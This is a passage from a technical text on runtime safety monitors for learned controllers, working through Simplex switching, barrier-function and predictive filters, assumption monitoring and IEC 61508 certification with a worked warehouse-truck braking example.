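It requires one comparison per cycle. On the truck, the backup brakes at the full 5 m/s² from 3.6 metres, or from 4.85 metres with the delay included.

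A program that runs in cycles can't act exactly on the boundary, so it has to look ahead. If the monitor checked the distance every 0.1 seconds and switched only after measuring less than 3.6 metres, the truck could already be 3 metres from the obstacle and would hit it at about 2.4 m/s. To avoid this, the switch in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) computes every state that the system could reach by the end of the next cycle under the proposed command, and passes the command only if all of these states lie in the safe set.

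Hard switching typically fails by chattering. The backup moves the system slightly inside the boundary, and the switch returns control to the learned controller, which drives straight back to the boundary. Maderbacher and colleagues saw this in a model of two connected water tanks. Their stand-in for a learned controller kept the inflow always high, and the system ended up switching rapidly between the two controllers with the tanks nearly full. On the truck, the same pattern would jolt the load and wear out the brakes.

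Designers usually keep the backup in charge for a minimum period after each switch. Hess and colleagues point out that lengthening this period reduces chattering but leaves the learned controller idle more of the time.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function filter starts earlier and brakes more gently. It applies a limit inside the safe set as well as on its boundary:

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

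where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The system may approach the boundary, but it has to approach more slowly the closer it gets. On the boundary itself the rule becomes Nagumo's condition. In each cycle, the filter picks the permitted command closest to the learned one, by minimising ½(a − a_learned)² subject to this limit.

Hess and colleagues choose α(h) = 2h. With the truck's braking of 5 m/s², the limit on acceleration works out as

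a ≤ 10h/v − 5

At 8 metres and 6 m/s, h is 4.4 metres and the filter still lets the truck accelerate at up to 2.3 m/s². At 6.6 metres, h is 3 metres and this limit reaches zero, so from there the filter overrides a network that is only holding its speed. The braking builds up gradually and peaks at about 4 m/s². If the network commands full acceleration, the filter intervenes earlier, at 9.6 metres.

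The factor of 2 is a design choice. If the network holds its speed, braking would begin at 9.6 metres with a factor of 1 and at 4.2 metres, close to the hard switch, with a factor of 10. The allowance for delay is still needed despite the earlier start, because the formula assumes the brakes respond at once. The standard version also assumes no disturbances, though robust versions exist.

If the command enters the system's equations linearly, the filter only has to solve a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem for which fast methods exist. Finding a valid h is harder. Hess and colleagues report that there is no general method for finding one, and that functions designed by hand are typically conservative, meaning that they exclude many safe states. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, a 2022 survey by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, similarly describes affine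 barrier functions, whose boundaries are straight lines or flat planes, as easy to compute but overly conservative.

The truck shows how restrictive this can be. An engineer who wanted a straight line instead of the curve v²/(2b) could use d ≥ 1.2v. This set is invariant for speeds up to 6 m/s, but at full speed its boundary is 7.2 metres from the obstacle, twice the necessary distance. At 1 m/s the truck could stop in 10 centimetres, but the boundary is 1.2 metres away, so the truck would hardly move in a narrow aisle.

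### Predictive filters

A predictive filter doesn't need the full safe set in advance. In each cycle it searches for a complete plan that begins close to the learned command and ends in a state that is obviously safe. For the vehicle in the example, Hess and colleagues use 30 steps of 0.05 seconds:

minimise ½(a₀ − a_learned)² subject to |aᵢ| ≤ 5, dᵢ ≥ 0 at every step, and v ≤ 0 at the last step

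The final condition requires the vehicle to have stopped. If a plan exists that starts with the learned command, the filter lets the command through. Otherwise it changes the first command as little as possible. The vehicle covers 0.3 metres per step at 6 m/s, so braking begins at about 3.8 metres, nearly as late as with the ideal switch. The filter does this without being given a formula for the stopping distance.

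The 1.5-second horizon is long enough for the truck to stop from 7.5 m/s. A 20-step horizon would be long enough to stop from only 5 m/s, so the filter would find no valid plan for a truck moving at 6 m/s, even in an empty hall.

The filter has to solve an optimisation problem over the whole horizon in every cycle. For nonlinear systems, Hess and colleagues name the worst-case computing time and the reliability of the solver as the main difficulties. The filter typically fails by having no solution when the next command is due.

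One remedy is to store the last plan that passed verification. Abate, Feron and Coogan, in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, describe a mechanism that lets a system leave the backup's region only if it has a verified sequence of commands for returning. The mechanism stores this sequence, and if it can't verify the next proposal, it executes the stored commands and then hands over to the backup. A truck could use a stored plan the same way when its solver runs out of time, provided a program independent of the solver detects the missed deadline.

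| | Hard switch | Barrier function filter | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking starts, without delay | 3.6 m | 6.6 m | About 3.8 m |
| Strongest braking | 5 m/s² | About 4 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Work in each cycle | One comparison | A small optimisation problem | An optimisation over the whole horizon |
| Typical failure | Chattering | Conservative safe set | No solution in time |

For the truck, the hard switch is the best candidate for the safety function, because its program is short and its computing time is easy to bound. The designers can still put a barrier function filter in front of it to make everyday braking smoother, and the hard switch then rarely has to act. The filter stays outside the safety function if they claim no credit for it.

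### Reachability analysis and the cost of more variables

The truck's safe set can be written in one line because its stopping problem has only two variables. For more complicated systems, engineers can compute the set numerically with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis. This method treats control as a game between two players, where one chooses commands to keep the system away from harmful states and the other chooses the worst permitted disturbances. The states from which the first player can always win form the largest possible safe set, so a monitor that uses it intervenes as rarely as possible.

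The computation runs over a grid of states, and the time and memory it needs grow exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values for each variable, two variables give 10,000 grid points, four give 100 million and six give a trillion. A truck model with two position coordinates, heading, speed, steering angle and load sway would have six. At four bytes a point, the result alone would fill 4 terabytes. Hess and colleagues list ways to reduce the computation, such as splitting the system into smaller parts or refining the grid only where necessary, but they still regard the method as intractable for systems with many variables. The method also introduces numerical errors, which the designers have to cover with a margin.

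According to Könighofer and colleagues, computing the least restrictive enforcement is undecidable for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete changes of mode, so no algorithm can do it in every case. Practical tools therefore compute a region that contains every reachable state and some unreachable ones. If this region avoids the harmful states, the system is safe, but because the region includes unreachable states, the tool can also reject states that the backup could have handled.

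Maderbacher and colleagues reduce this waste by enlarging the proven region during operation. When a command would take the system outside the region, their program immediately tries to prove that the backup could keep the system safe from there. In simulations of a racing car on models of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits, most new proofs came in the first lap, and later laps needed about 40 each. With small steps, the program extended the region 2,945 times over 7.5 laps, and the backup intervened 123 times. With steps four times as large, it extended the region only 803 times, but the backup intervened 268 times because more of the attempted proofs failed.

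On a desktop computer, the initial region took about 20 minutes to compute, each further proof took less than a second, and each switching test took about 10 milliseconds. The switching test would be fast enough for the truck if 10 milliseconds were a guaranteed maximum, but it is only a typical time on a desktop. The results for the car are of little use for judging braking because the model lets the car change its speed instantly, and making the same assumption for the truck would remove the problem the monitor has to solve.

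A region that grows in service also fits IEC 61508 poorly, because every extension changes the safety function after the assessor has approved it. Maderbacher and colleagues allow collecting the new states and checking them offline. A truck manufacturer could do this in simulation and freeze the region before release.

### What qualifies as a backup controller

The switching distance is valid only for a particular backup controller. If the backup brakes less strongly than the calculation assumes, the monitor will hand over control too late for the backup to stop the truck. Maderbacher and colleagues criticise much of the work on Simplex for assuming a verified backup and a correct switch. Their method first analyses the backup together with the system it controls, and aborts if that analysis finds a harmful state.

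The truck's backup controller is part of the safety function, so at SIL 2 it needs its own evidence. The stopping-distance calculation shows that braking at 5 m/s² keeps the truck in the safe set, but brake tests have to show that the truck can brake that hard with its heaviest load. A long service record with an older controller would support the claim, but only for the states in which that controller operated, so a record of braking only from 3 m/s would provide little evidence about braking from 6 m/s.

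The backup must also be ready to take over at any moment. Simple braking needs no preparation, but many controllers keep an internal memory, such as a running sum of past errors. If these values are out of date when the backup takes over, its first command may be wrong at a point when the system has no margin for error. In the Graz design, the switch keeps this internal state up to date while the other controller is in charge, and the proof covers it too.

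Braking can cause harm too. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) therefore extends shields, a kind of safety filter for systems with a finite number of states, to limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Suppose the load slides off if the truck brakes harder than 3 m/s². A backup controller that stays within this limit needs 6 metres to stop from full speed, and with the 0.1-second delay the monitor must act at about 7.7 metres instead of 4.85. The designers have to choose between securing the load better and accepting many more interventions.

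A shield takes longer to compute with each additional limit. Checking acceleration requires three successive positions, and checking jerk requires four. In the worst case, each higher-order limit multiplies the work by the number of positions. For a vehicle on a grid of about 40 by 40 positions with limits up to jerk, the basic method took 39.7 seconds on a laptop, and an improved method that adds one limit at a time took 1.4 seconds. On a grid of about 540 by 120 with one more order, the improved method took 24 seconds and the basic one exceeded the one-minute time limit. None of the methods could solve a variant with a higher top speed and looser limits. A manufacturer can let such a calculation run for days before release, so the one-minute limit matters less than how quickly the times grow.

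Finally, the backup needs a safe state that it can reach, which for an aircraft in the air cannot be standstill. Abate and colleagues define a backup by the region from which it can keep the system within its safety specification for ever. This definition covers aircraft because a backup can satisfy it by holding height, speed and attitude within certain limits, as well as by stopping. Hess and colleagues list quadrotors and the protection of an aircraft's flight envelope (its permitted range of speeds and attitudes) among the applications of reachability-based filters.

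A backup that relies on fuel or a battery cannot keep the system safe for ever. A drone's backup can hover safely for a few minutes, but then it has to land, so every state in its safe set must have a landing place within range and enough charge to reach it. The monitor has to track charge as well as height and speed, and hand over while a landing is still possible. This backup needs navigation and a working flight controller, so it will need far more evidence than the truck's.

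### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built both kinds of backup and tested them on real machines. In each case, a hypervisor divided one computer into two isolated domains. The neural network ran under Linux in the untrusted domain. The monitor and backup ran in the other domain, which also read the safety-relevant sensors and drove the motors, so the network could reach the motors only through that domain. The hypervisor also partitioned the cache and reserved memory bandwidth to limit timing interference. Three of the seven authors hold shares in the company that makes the hypervisor.

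The first machine was a rotary inverted pendulum, a rod that a motorised arm balances upright. It falls if the motor stops, so the backup has to keep balancing it. Nesti and colleagues used a conventional linear controller and estimated the region from which it can bring the rod back upright. They approximated this region by an ellipsoid:

xᵀPx < 1

where x contains the two angles and their speeds, and P is a matrix chosen to make the ellipsoid as large as possible. The value of xᵀPx serves as an index of instability. At 1 the monitor switches to the backup. It also checks whether the network's messages are arriving on time.

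The network was small, with 769 parameters, and was trained in simulation. When the experimenters pushed the rod, the network drove the index up, the monitor switched, and the backup brought the rod back toward vertical. Computing the index took at most 0.4 microseconds over 10,000 samples. The full loop through the network and back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, against a control period of 4 milliseconds. The slowest case left a margin of less than 1%, which is acceptable only because the monitor can work without the network's output.

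The evidence for the switching point is weaker than the formula suggests. To guarantee stability, the monitor should predict the state one step ahead, because a single bad command could carry the pendulum past the boundary. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this but leave the prediction out because computing time was limited, the ellipsoid was conservative and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They simulated the backup from starting points on the ellipsoid's boundary, with model parameters varied by 5%, and it never failed, but they note that such sampling gives no absolute guarantee. An assessor would want either the one-step prediction or a proof that one step can't cross the margin.

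The second machine, a wheeled rover in a corridor, is closer to the truck. Its laser scanner delivered ten scans a second, and the monitor sorted the distances into three zones. The monitor limited the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle zone, and it stopped the rover in the inner zone. The rover used its camera only to detect a QR code marking the end of the corridor. The monitor processed the laser data itself and passed the distances to the network, so the safety function did not depend on learned perception.

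Nesti and colleagues first drove the rover towards a wall at its top speed of about 3 m/s to check that the zones left enough room to stop. They then threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond scan period. When they simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands, the rover finished its course of about 20 metres without a safety stop because the outer two zones limited its speed. They recorded no missed obstacles and no false stops.

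These tests show that the arrangement works on inexpensive hardware and that the isolation adds little delay, with more than 99% of messages making the round trip between the domains in 10 microseconds or less. The tests are too few to support a failure rate. Nesti and colleagues set the zone boundaries by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor, and they kept the side zones small to avoid constant stops between walls about 2 metres apart. Small side zones were acceptable at the network's normal maximum of 1 m/s, but they make the side protection depend on the network's own speed limit. The rover's trusted domain also ran Linux and a large robotics framework, which sometimes behaved unexpectedly. For a SIL 2 function, the manufacturer would need evidence for all of that software. The pendulum's real-time operating system would be a better starting point.

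### Handing control back

Once the backup has brought the system to safety, a person or an automatic rule must determine when the learned controller may resume. In the basic algorithm of Abate and colleagues, the learned controller never resumes. They also describe a less strict version in which it resumes as soon as the system is back in the backup's region. The guarantee still holds, even though the learned controller has just proved faulty, because the mechanism will also catch its next unsafe proposal.

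Returning control to the learned controller exactly at the boundary can cause chattering, so the threshold for returning control should lie well inside the threshold for switching to the backup. On the pendulum, the monitor switched to the backup controller at an index of 1 and switched back only below 0.1. Nesti and colleagues chose 0.1 by experience. This value affects how often the controllers switch, but safety depends on the outer threshold.

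The rover's speed limits ended automatically when it left the outer zones, but after a full stop in the inner zone, an operator had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again. A person can notice things the monitor doesn't measure, such as a box that has slid off or someone lying beside the wheels. In a large warehouse, however, waiting for an operator at every stop would be expensive, and staff who confirm dozens of harmless stops a day may start confirming them without looking.

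For the truck, the designers could allow an automatic restart once the scanner has detected at least 8 metres of clear floor for two seconds, and require an operator to restart it after, say, three interventions within an hour. Without such a limit, a faulty network could keep driving the truck however often it needed rescuing. Abate and colleagues' guarantee assumes a mechanism that never fails, but the truck's monitor may miss one rescue in 20,000. A network that needs rescuing every minute would need 20,000 rescues in about two weeks of continuous operation.

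## Detecting when the development assumptions no longer hold

The switching distance of 3.6 metres prevents a collision only if the truck can brake at 5 m/s². Suppose a leaking roof leaves a film of water in one aisle, where the truck can brake at only 3 m/s². The network fails to slow down for someone standing ahead, and the monitor hands over to the backup controller at exactly 3.6 metres. The truck now needs 6 metres to stop, so it hits the person at

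√(6² − 2 × 3 × 3.6) ≈ 3.8 m/s

Before the switch, the monitor could not detect the problem because its margin, h = d − v²/(2 × 5), is the same on wet and dry floors for a given distance and speed. Once the truck brakes, the distance to the person shrinks by v metres per second, but the calculated stopping distance shrinks by only 0.6v. The margin therefore falls below zero at a rate of 0.4v, or 2.4 metres per second at first. The monitor can now detect the problem, but the backup controller is already braking as hard as it can. Even if the designers had allowed for braking as weak as 4 m/s², the system would have switched at 4.5 metres and the truck would still have hit the person at 3 m/s.

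State monitoring checks whether the system is inside the safe set, while assumption monitoring checks whether the conditions the designers assumed when calculating that set still hold. The two are easy to confuse. Hess and colleagues state in a summary table that safety filters detect deviations from development assumptions, but they acknowledge elsewhere that a filter does not detect data drift. To follow the monitoring recommendation, a project needs separate checks on the brakes, the sensors and the surroundings.

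### Assumptions as part of the safety argument

The case for making these checks part of certification goes back to Rushby's *Runtime Certification* (2008). He observed that certified aircraft software rarely failed in situations its developers had anticipated, and he expected most remaining failures to come from violated assumptions. An assumption can be wrong from the start or become wrong when the environment changes and the software isn't updated.

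Rushby proposed writing the safety argument as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

The design S provably meets the requirement R if the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ are true. Engineers can then look for evidence that each assumption is true, work out what could make it false and what would follow, and in some cases have a program check it during operation. These runtime checks were not intended to replace testing and analysis before release.

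For the truck, R is that it stops before reaching an obstacle. The main assumptions are:

| Assumption | Possible check during operation | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes deliver 5 m/s² | Compare commanded with measured deceleration | A wet patch where the truck has not yet braked hard |
| The brakes take hold within 0.1 seconds | Time each message and each brake response | A delay that first occurs in an emergency |
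| The scanner detects every obstacle | Scan targets at known positions | A person above the scanning plane |
| Obstacles stand still | Compare successive scans | Someone who starts walking after the switch |
| The network needs rescuing at most once in 100 hours | Count the rescues | Rescues that the monitor missed |

The last check, comparing the number of rescues with the number expected, takes the least effort. A fleet of 100 trucks, each driving 5,000 hours a year, should need about 14 rescues a day. If a software update raises this to 140, the operator can notice within a day.

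Under IEC 61508, whether a check is part of the safety function depends on what the designers rely on it to do. If they assume braking of 3 m/s² everywhere, the switching distance, including delay, increases from 4.85 to about 7.7 metres, and a floor sensor is an extra precaution. If they keep the shorter distance and rely on the sensor to slow the truck on wet floors, the truck can't stop in time without it. The sensor is then part of the safety function, and the designers need evidence for it at SIL 2. The safety requirements specification should list each assumption with its check, the response and the time allowed for detection, or explain why no check is needed.

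### Operating domain and sensors

The most direct checks test whether the system is still within its operating domain, the conditions in which its designers intend it to work. According to Hess and colleagues, the standards for road vehicles call for detecting when a vehicle approaches or leaves this domain and for starting a controlled fallback, usually a manoeuvre that ends in a state of minimal risk. The truck's domain might include loads up to one tonne, the aisles on its map and dry floors. A load cell, a position check and leak detectors under the roof could each cover one of these conditions.

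These checks can give an early warning. For example, a leak detector can close an aisle before any truck enters it. But the checks cover only the conditions that somebody listed. A water sensor won't respond to spilled plastic granules, which can reduce braking just as much.

Sensor plausibility checks compare readings with one another and with physical limits. They should also check the age of the data, because a safety filter needs fresh state estimates with justified error bounds (*Physical AI*, 2026). At 6 m/s, a distance reading that is 0.2 seconds old is wrong by 1.2 metres.

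An implausible reading can still be correct. If the measured distance drops from 20 metres to 3 metres between two scans, the scanner may be faulty, or someone may have stepped out from behind a rack. A program that discards the reading as an error would leave that person unprotected. The same mistake caused the reset that blanked the displays of Flight 903. The truck should slow down or brake when a reading is implausible.

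Some assumptions about sensors can't be checked directly. Rushby describes a Boeing 777 near Perth in August 2005 whose unit for measuring motion and air data restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although the restart program assumed there would be at most one. The autopilot then responded to essentially random inputs, and the aircraft made a series of wild movements. Checking the assumption would have required knowing which accelerometers were faulty, which isn't always possible. Rushby suggests switching the autopilot to a different source of air data in such a case, because a second unit with the same software may not have the same faulty parts.

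### Comparing the motion with the proved model

A safety proof for the truck is about a mathematical model of it, so the designers can check whether the real truck moves as the model allows. ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University published in 2014, derives this check from the model and its safety proof. One monitor tests each command before it takes effect. Another tests whether the model permits the change between successive measurements. As long as both tests pass, the proof applies to the observed behaviour. A third monitor allows for limited disturbances and tests whether the next state would still be safe.

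Suppose the model allows braking between 4 and 6 m/s² and the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds. After a full braking command has taken effect, the new speed must satisfy

v_old − 0.6 ≤ v_new ≤ v_old − 0.4

On the wet floor, the truck slows from 6 to 5.7 m/s in one cycle. Under the model, the speed should be at most 5.6 m/s, so the test fails. To detect this difference, the monitor needs either speed measurements accurate to a few centimetres per second or data from several cycles.

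The test checks the brakes only when the truck brakes hard. If the network normally brakes at 2 m/s², the wet floor can supply that deceleration, and the truck moves exactly as it would on a dry floor. It could therefore drive along the wet aisle all day without failing the test. The designers could add short braking tests, for example full braking for 0.2 seconds when nobody is near. The truck would lose 1 m/s on a dry floor and 0.6 m/s on the wet one. However, each braking test covers only the stretch of floor where it takes place, and it jolts the load.

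Engineers can also write such conditions by hand in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how signals change over time. One formula for the brakes is

□ (full braking commanded → ◇[0, 0.2 s] deceleration ≥ 4 m/s²)

The box means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and the diamond with its interval means "at some moment within the next 0.2 seconds". Whenever the backup commands full braking, the deceleration must therefore reach at least 4 m/s² within 0.2 seconds. On the wet floor it never exceeds 3 m/s², so the monitor reports a violation after 0.2 seconds.

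Without the time limit, the formula would require only that the brakes work eventually, and no finite recording could violate it. Rushby notes that monitoring can enforce only properties of the form "nothing bad happens", but that a deadline turns "something good eventually happens" into such a property. His example is a rule that an aircraft's fuel pumps must run at least once an hour.

Many tools also calculate the margin by which a signal meets or misses the condition. If the condition requires a deceleration of at least 4 m/s², a measured 5 m/s² passes by 1 m/s² and 3 m/s² fails by the same amount. If the margin falls from 1 to 0.3 m/s² over several weeks, maintenance staff can replace the brake pads before the assumption fails.

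A handwritten formula can omit something the proof needs. If the wheels lock on the wet floor, a speed sensor on the axle reads zero while the truck is still sliding. The calculated deceleration is then enormous, which satisfies the formula above but violates the condition derived from the model, because that condition also limits how quickly the speed can drop. An engineer could add this limit to the formula, but only after recognizing that it was needed.

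### Inputs unlike the training data

For learned components, much research concerns out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs that differ from the training data. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) distinguish several kinds of unfamiliar input. An object may belong to a category missing from the training data, such as a dog in front of a car whose network was trained without dogs. The image may differ because of fog or a failing camera. A familiar object may also look unfamiliar, as when a pedestrian detector trained on summer images encounters people in winter clothes. A backup sensor can help when a camera fails but does little to help the detector recognise people in winter clothes.

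An input's unfamiliarity is not a reliable sign of danger. A newly polished floor that reflects the ceiling lights may look very unusual to the truck's camera and cause no errors. A thin film of clear oil may be dangerous even though it looks ordinary. Networks also make mistakes on inputs that resemble their training data. The best image classifier in the survey was wrong on about 9% of the test images in a standard benchmark. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend judging a monitor by how many wrong predictions it catches rather than by how well it recognises unfamiliar data.

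This affects the calculation for a learned person detector inside the safety function. Suppose the detector misses one person in 100 and a second monitor recognises 95% of unfamiliar images. If the monitor also catches 95% of the images in which the detector misses someone, there will be one unnoticed miss per 2,000 people, which would meet the allowance used earlier for such a detector. But a test on unfamiliar images in general does not measure how many of the detector's misses the monitor catches, so its 95% cannot be assumed in this calculation.

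Published detection rates also depend on how large the change is. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, cites a detector for mobile networks that caught between 62% and 99% of falsified measurements, depending on how far the attackers had amplified the values. Those figures don't apply to a warehouse camera, but the spread is a reason to ask for results on small changes as well as large ones.

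Researchers often compare detectors at a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, so one in 20 triggers a false alarm. At ten images a second, that is one every two seconds. Designers would have to raise the threshold or require several alarms in a row, and either change makes the detector slower or less sensitive.

Some monitors set their warning threshold by conformal prediction, which uses a calibration sample to keep the rate of warnings below a chosen limit. This guarantee assumes that new data are exchangeable with the calibration data, meaning roughly that both come from the same conditions and their order does not matter. Rearranging a warehouse can violate this assumption. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) adds that the guarantee applies to the monitor's score and does not by itself prove the system safe when conditions change.

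Because the network is outside the safety function and the monitor has its own scanner, the truck can stop in time without out-of-distribution detection. Such detection can still give early warning that the backup controller will have to take over more often.

### Monitors for learned certificates

Because valid barrier functions are hard to design by hand, some developers train a neural network as one. The safety argument then assumes that this network, the learned certificate, satisfies the barrier conditions in every state. Checking this before release can take too long. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, ran an existing verification tool on certificates for one satellite approaching another, a problem with six variables. The tool verified a network with two layers of eight neurons in 50 seconds and one with four such layers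 in about four minutes. It produced no result within two hours for a network with eight layers of 16 neurons.

An alternative is to verify only the states that the satellite could reach soon. In each cycle, the monitor computes a region containing every state reachable within a set time, given the known limits on thrust. If the region includes an unsafe state, the monitor searches for the certificate's boundary between that state and the current state, and checks the barrier conditions there. The network is linear within each of many small cells, so each check requires only a set of linear inequalities. If a check fails, the system can switch to a backup.

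If no warning has occurred, the certificate is proven to hold along the system's future path for the chosen period. The proof assumes that the computed region contains that path and that each check finishes before the next observation.

Henzinger and colleagues tested six networks on 323 simulated runs. For the network on which the offline tool was inconclusive, the monitor found possible violations in 5 runs with a 4-second prediction horizon and in 164 with a 20-second horizon. Longer horizons give earlier warnings but also include more states that the satellite would never reach. The average computing time stayed below 16 milliseconds per cycle, compared with a control interval of 100 milliseconds. An assessor would need the longest time rather than the average, because a single late check breaks the guarantee.

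This monitor would not have helped on the wet floor. It predicts with the system model, as Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge, so it can find errors in the certificate but not in the model. For a truck modelled with braking of 5 m/s², it would confirm the boundary at 3.6 metres.

An earlier method, described in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024), works without a model. It uses two successive observations to estimate how fast the barrier value is changing, and reports any state where the barrier conditions fail. On the truck, this could detect the wet floor, but only after hard braking had begun. Yu and colleagues used the reported states mainly for retraining. In a simulation of a delivery drone flying among 1,024 others, retraining raised the share of time spent outside the unsafe states from 93.99% to 99.13% in the best version,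 compared with 96.61% when retraining used only collisions. The method does not guarantee that the retrained network is correct.

### A statistical alarm

Random disturbances make it harder to tell whether a certificate has failed, because a single bad step may be due to chance. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu et al., 2026) treats the question as a statistical test. Its barrier function B uses the opposite sign convention to h. B is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the certificate is valid, the expected value of B never rises from one step to the next, and the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most B's initial value.

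The monitor in effect bets against the certificate. It starts with a score of 1 and updates it at every step:

M_new = M_old × (1 + λδ)

Here δ is the latest change in B, and λ is a stake that the monitor sets before observing that change. If the certificate is valid, the score does not grow on average, however the stakes are set. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the score ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. The bound holds for the whole run, however often the monitor checks the score, so the method is called anytime-valid.

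The simplest stake is 1/B, which makes the score equal to the current value of B divided by its starting value. If B starts at 0.02, the alarm is raised when B reaches 0.4. Cao and colleagues instead adapt the stake to recent changes in B and stop betting while B is falling. On two systems with valid certificates, the alarm rate with the standard threshold was at most 0.9% from any starting state. On two systems with invalid certificates, they measured the share of starting states from which the alarm rate exceeded the permitted rate. With a threshold that demands stronger evidence early in a run, that share was 78% and 80% for adaptive betting, and 24% and 18% for the simple stake.

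The monitor was also tested on a robot arm with a learned controller, under faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When the arm stopped at the alarm, it left in 19. In some of those 19 runs, the arm was outside within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had accumulated enough evidence to raise the alarm.

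The guarantee covers false alarms only. Cao and colleagues make clear that the monitor detects evidence against the certificate and does not predict every unsafe event, so a system can approach danger without an alarm. The monitors therefore support different conclusions:

| Monitor | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Model compliance (ModelPlex) | The motion so far fits the proved model, within measurement error | The proof no longer covers the real system |
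| Online verification | The certificate holds for the period ahead, if the model is correct and the checks were on time | The certificate may fail somewhere the system could go |
| Statistical test | The evidence against the certificate is not yet strong enough | The certificate is invalid, or an event with a probability of at most α has occurred |

In a safety case, only the first two can support a claim that the system is currently safe, and both depend on stated conditions. The safety case can use a statistical monitor's alarm as a reason to stop the truck, but not the absence of an alarm as a reason to let it drive.

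### What false alarms cost

Suppose an assumption monitor on the truck runs ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. Each truck then has a false alarm about every 28 hours, and the fleet of 100 has about 50 a day. If the floor is actually wet once a month, nearly every alarm is false, and staff will soon stop taking them seriously.

The statistical monitor has the same problem, because its limit applies to each run separately. With α = 5% and 100 trips a day, a truck could have five false alarms a day. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a day below 5%, the designers would have to reduce α to 0.05%. The score would then have to reach 2,000 instead of 20 to raise an alarm, which would delay true alarms too.

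The robot tests show that this delay can lead to more unsafe runs. Cao and colleagues recorded the 19 unsafe runs with a threshold that is lower at the start of a run, and its limit on false alarms works out at about 27%. With the standard threshold and a limit of 10%, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs. With a threshold that requires stronger evidence early on, it left in 65.

An alarm can also be correct and still make no difference to safety. In one of the simulated systems, Cao and colleagues added a disturbance that invalidated the certificate. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of the runs, but the system never became unsafe. Rushby notes more generally that a particular run may not depend on the assumption that has failed. He suggests responses that range from recording the event to starting a recovery. He also advises diagnosing a fault only as precisely as the choice of response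 requires. For a jet engine, the options were doing nothing, reducing power, shutting the engine down and discharging its fire extinguisher.

The truck's designers could define a response that is stronger than recording the event but milder than stopping the truck. After a braking alarm, the monitor could recalculate the switching distance using a deceleration of 3 m/s² until someone has inspected the floor. A false alarm would then delay the truck but would not throw off its load. This is safe only if 3 m/s² is the lowest braking deceleration to expect, so the designers need to support the figure with brake tests on wet floors. They also need a rule that only an inspection can restore the original value, because a few gentle stops would not show how hard the truck can brake on that floor.

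### Alarms that come too late and conditions nobody can check

On the wet floor, the truck has to start braking 6 metres from the person, which is 2.4 metres, or 0.4 seconds, before the monitor would normally switch. A model-compliance monitor that tests the first 0.1 seconds of backup braking raises its alarm when the truck is 3.0 metres away at 5.7 m/s and needs 5.4 metres to stop. This is too late to protect this person, though the alarm can protect the next one. Henzinger and colleagues mention a similar limit for their own monitor, where the backup may not act in time if the system is already close to leaving the safe set. For every assumption, the designers should compare the time needed to detect that it has failed with the time the backup needs. If detection takes longer, they have to check the condition in advance, for example with leak detectors, or design for the worst case.

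Assumptions that nobody wrote down are harder to deal with. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) describes a simulated driving experiment in which researchers trained a backup policy with one switching threshold and tested it with others. They expected safety to change steadily with the threshold, but it did not. They suspect that both the small sample of 50 trials and the change of threshold contributed. During training, the backup had mostly taken over just before the car became unsafe. With an earlier switch, it took over far from any other car, in situations it had rarely encountered. Few engineers would have listed the threshold as an assumption, because switching earlier seems safer.

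As a partial remedy, Rushby suggests using a program to record how the software behaves during thorough testing, including the order in which its parts run and which relations between its variables always hold, and then to report any departure in service. He notes that Part 7 of IEC 61508 suggests a related check on the order of execution. A departure may reveal an unknown assumption or only a harmless case that nobody tested, so he recommends logging it if the harmless case is more likely. This check would probably miss the wet floor too, because the software runs as it did in the tests until the truck brakes hard.

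Finally, a monitor can only evaluate a condition if its measurements contain the necessary information. Al-Eryani points out that the monitor must be able to determine which side of the safety boundary the system is on, but not the system's full state. The truck's monitor has to determine whether the truck can still stop, but not whether an obstacle is a person or a pallet. But if someone leans out from a platform above the scanning plane, the scanner delivers the same readings as in an empty aisle. Even with a better algorithm or more training data, a monitor that uses only these readings has to treat both situations alike, so it either stops the truck in every empty aisle or fails to stop it for the person.

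## Using formal methods on the monitor and its software

The truck's switching condition is a one-line formula that someone has to turn into code. A compiler then has to translate the code into machine instructions, and a processor has to finish those instructions in time. A mistake at any of these steps can make the truck unsafe even if the proof about stopping distances is correct. Formal methods, which are mathematical and logical techniques for specifying software or systems and proving properties of them, can catch many of these mistakes. IEC 61508 recommends them, though only mildly for a SIL 2 monitor.

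### Ratings in the 2010 edition

IEC grades the software techniques in Part 3 according to the systematic capability that the software needs. Escher Technologies' *Embedded Software Development and Verification to IEC 61508 with Formal Methods*, a page by a company that sells verification tools, lists the ratings for formal methods:

| Activity | Table in Part 3 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
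| Specifying the software safety requirements | A.1 | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
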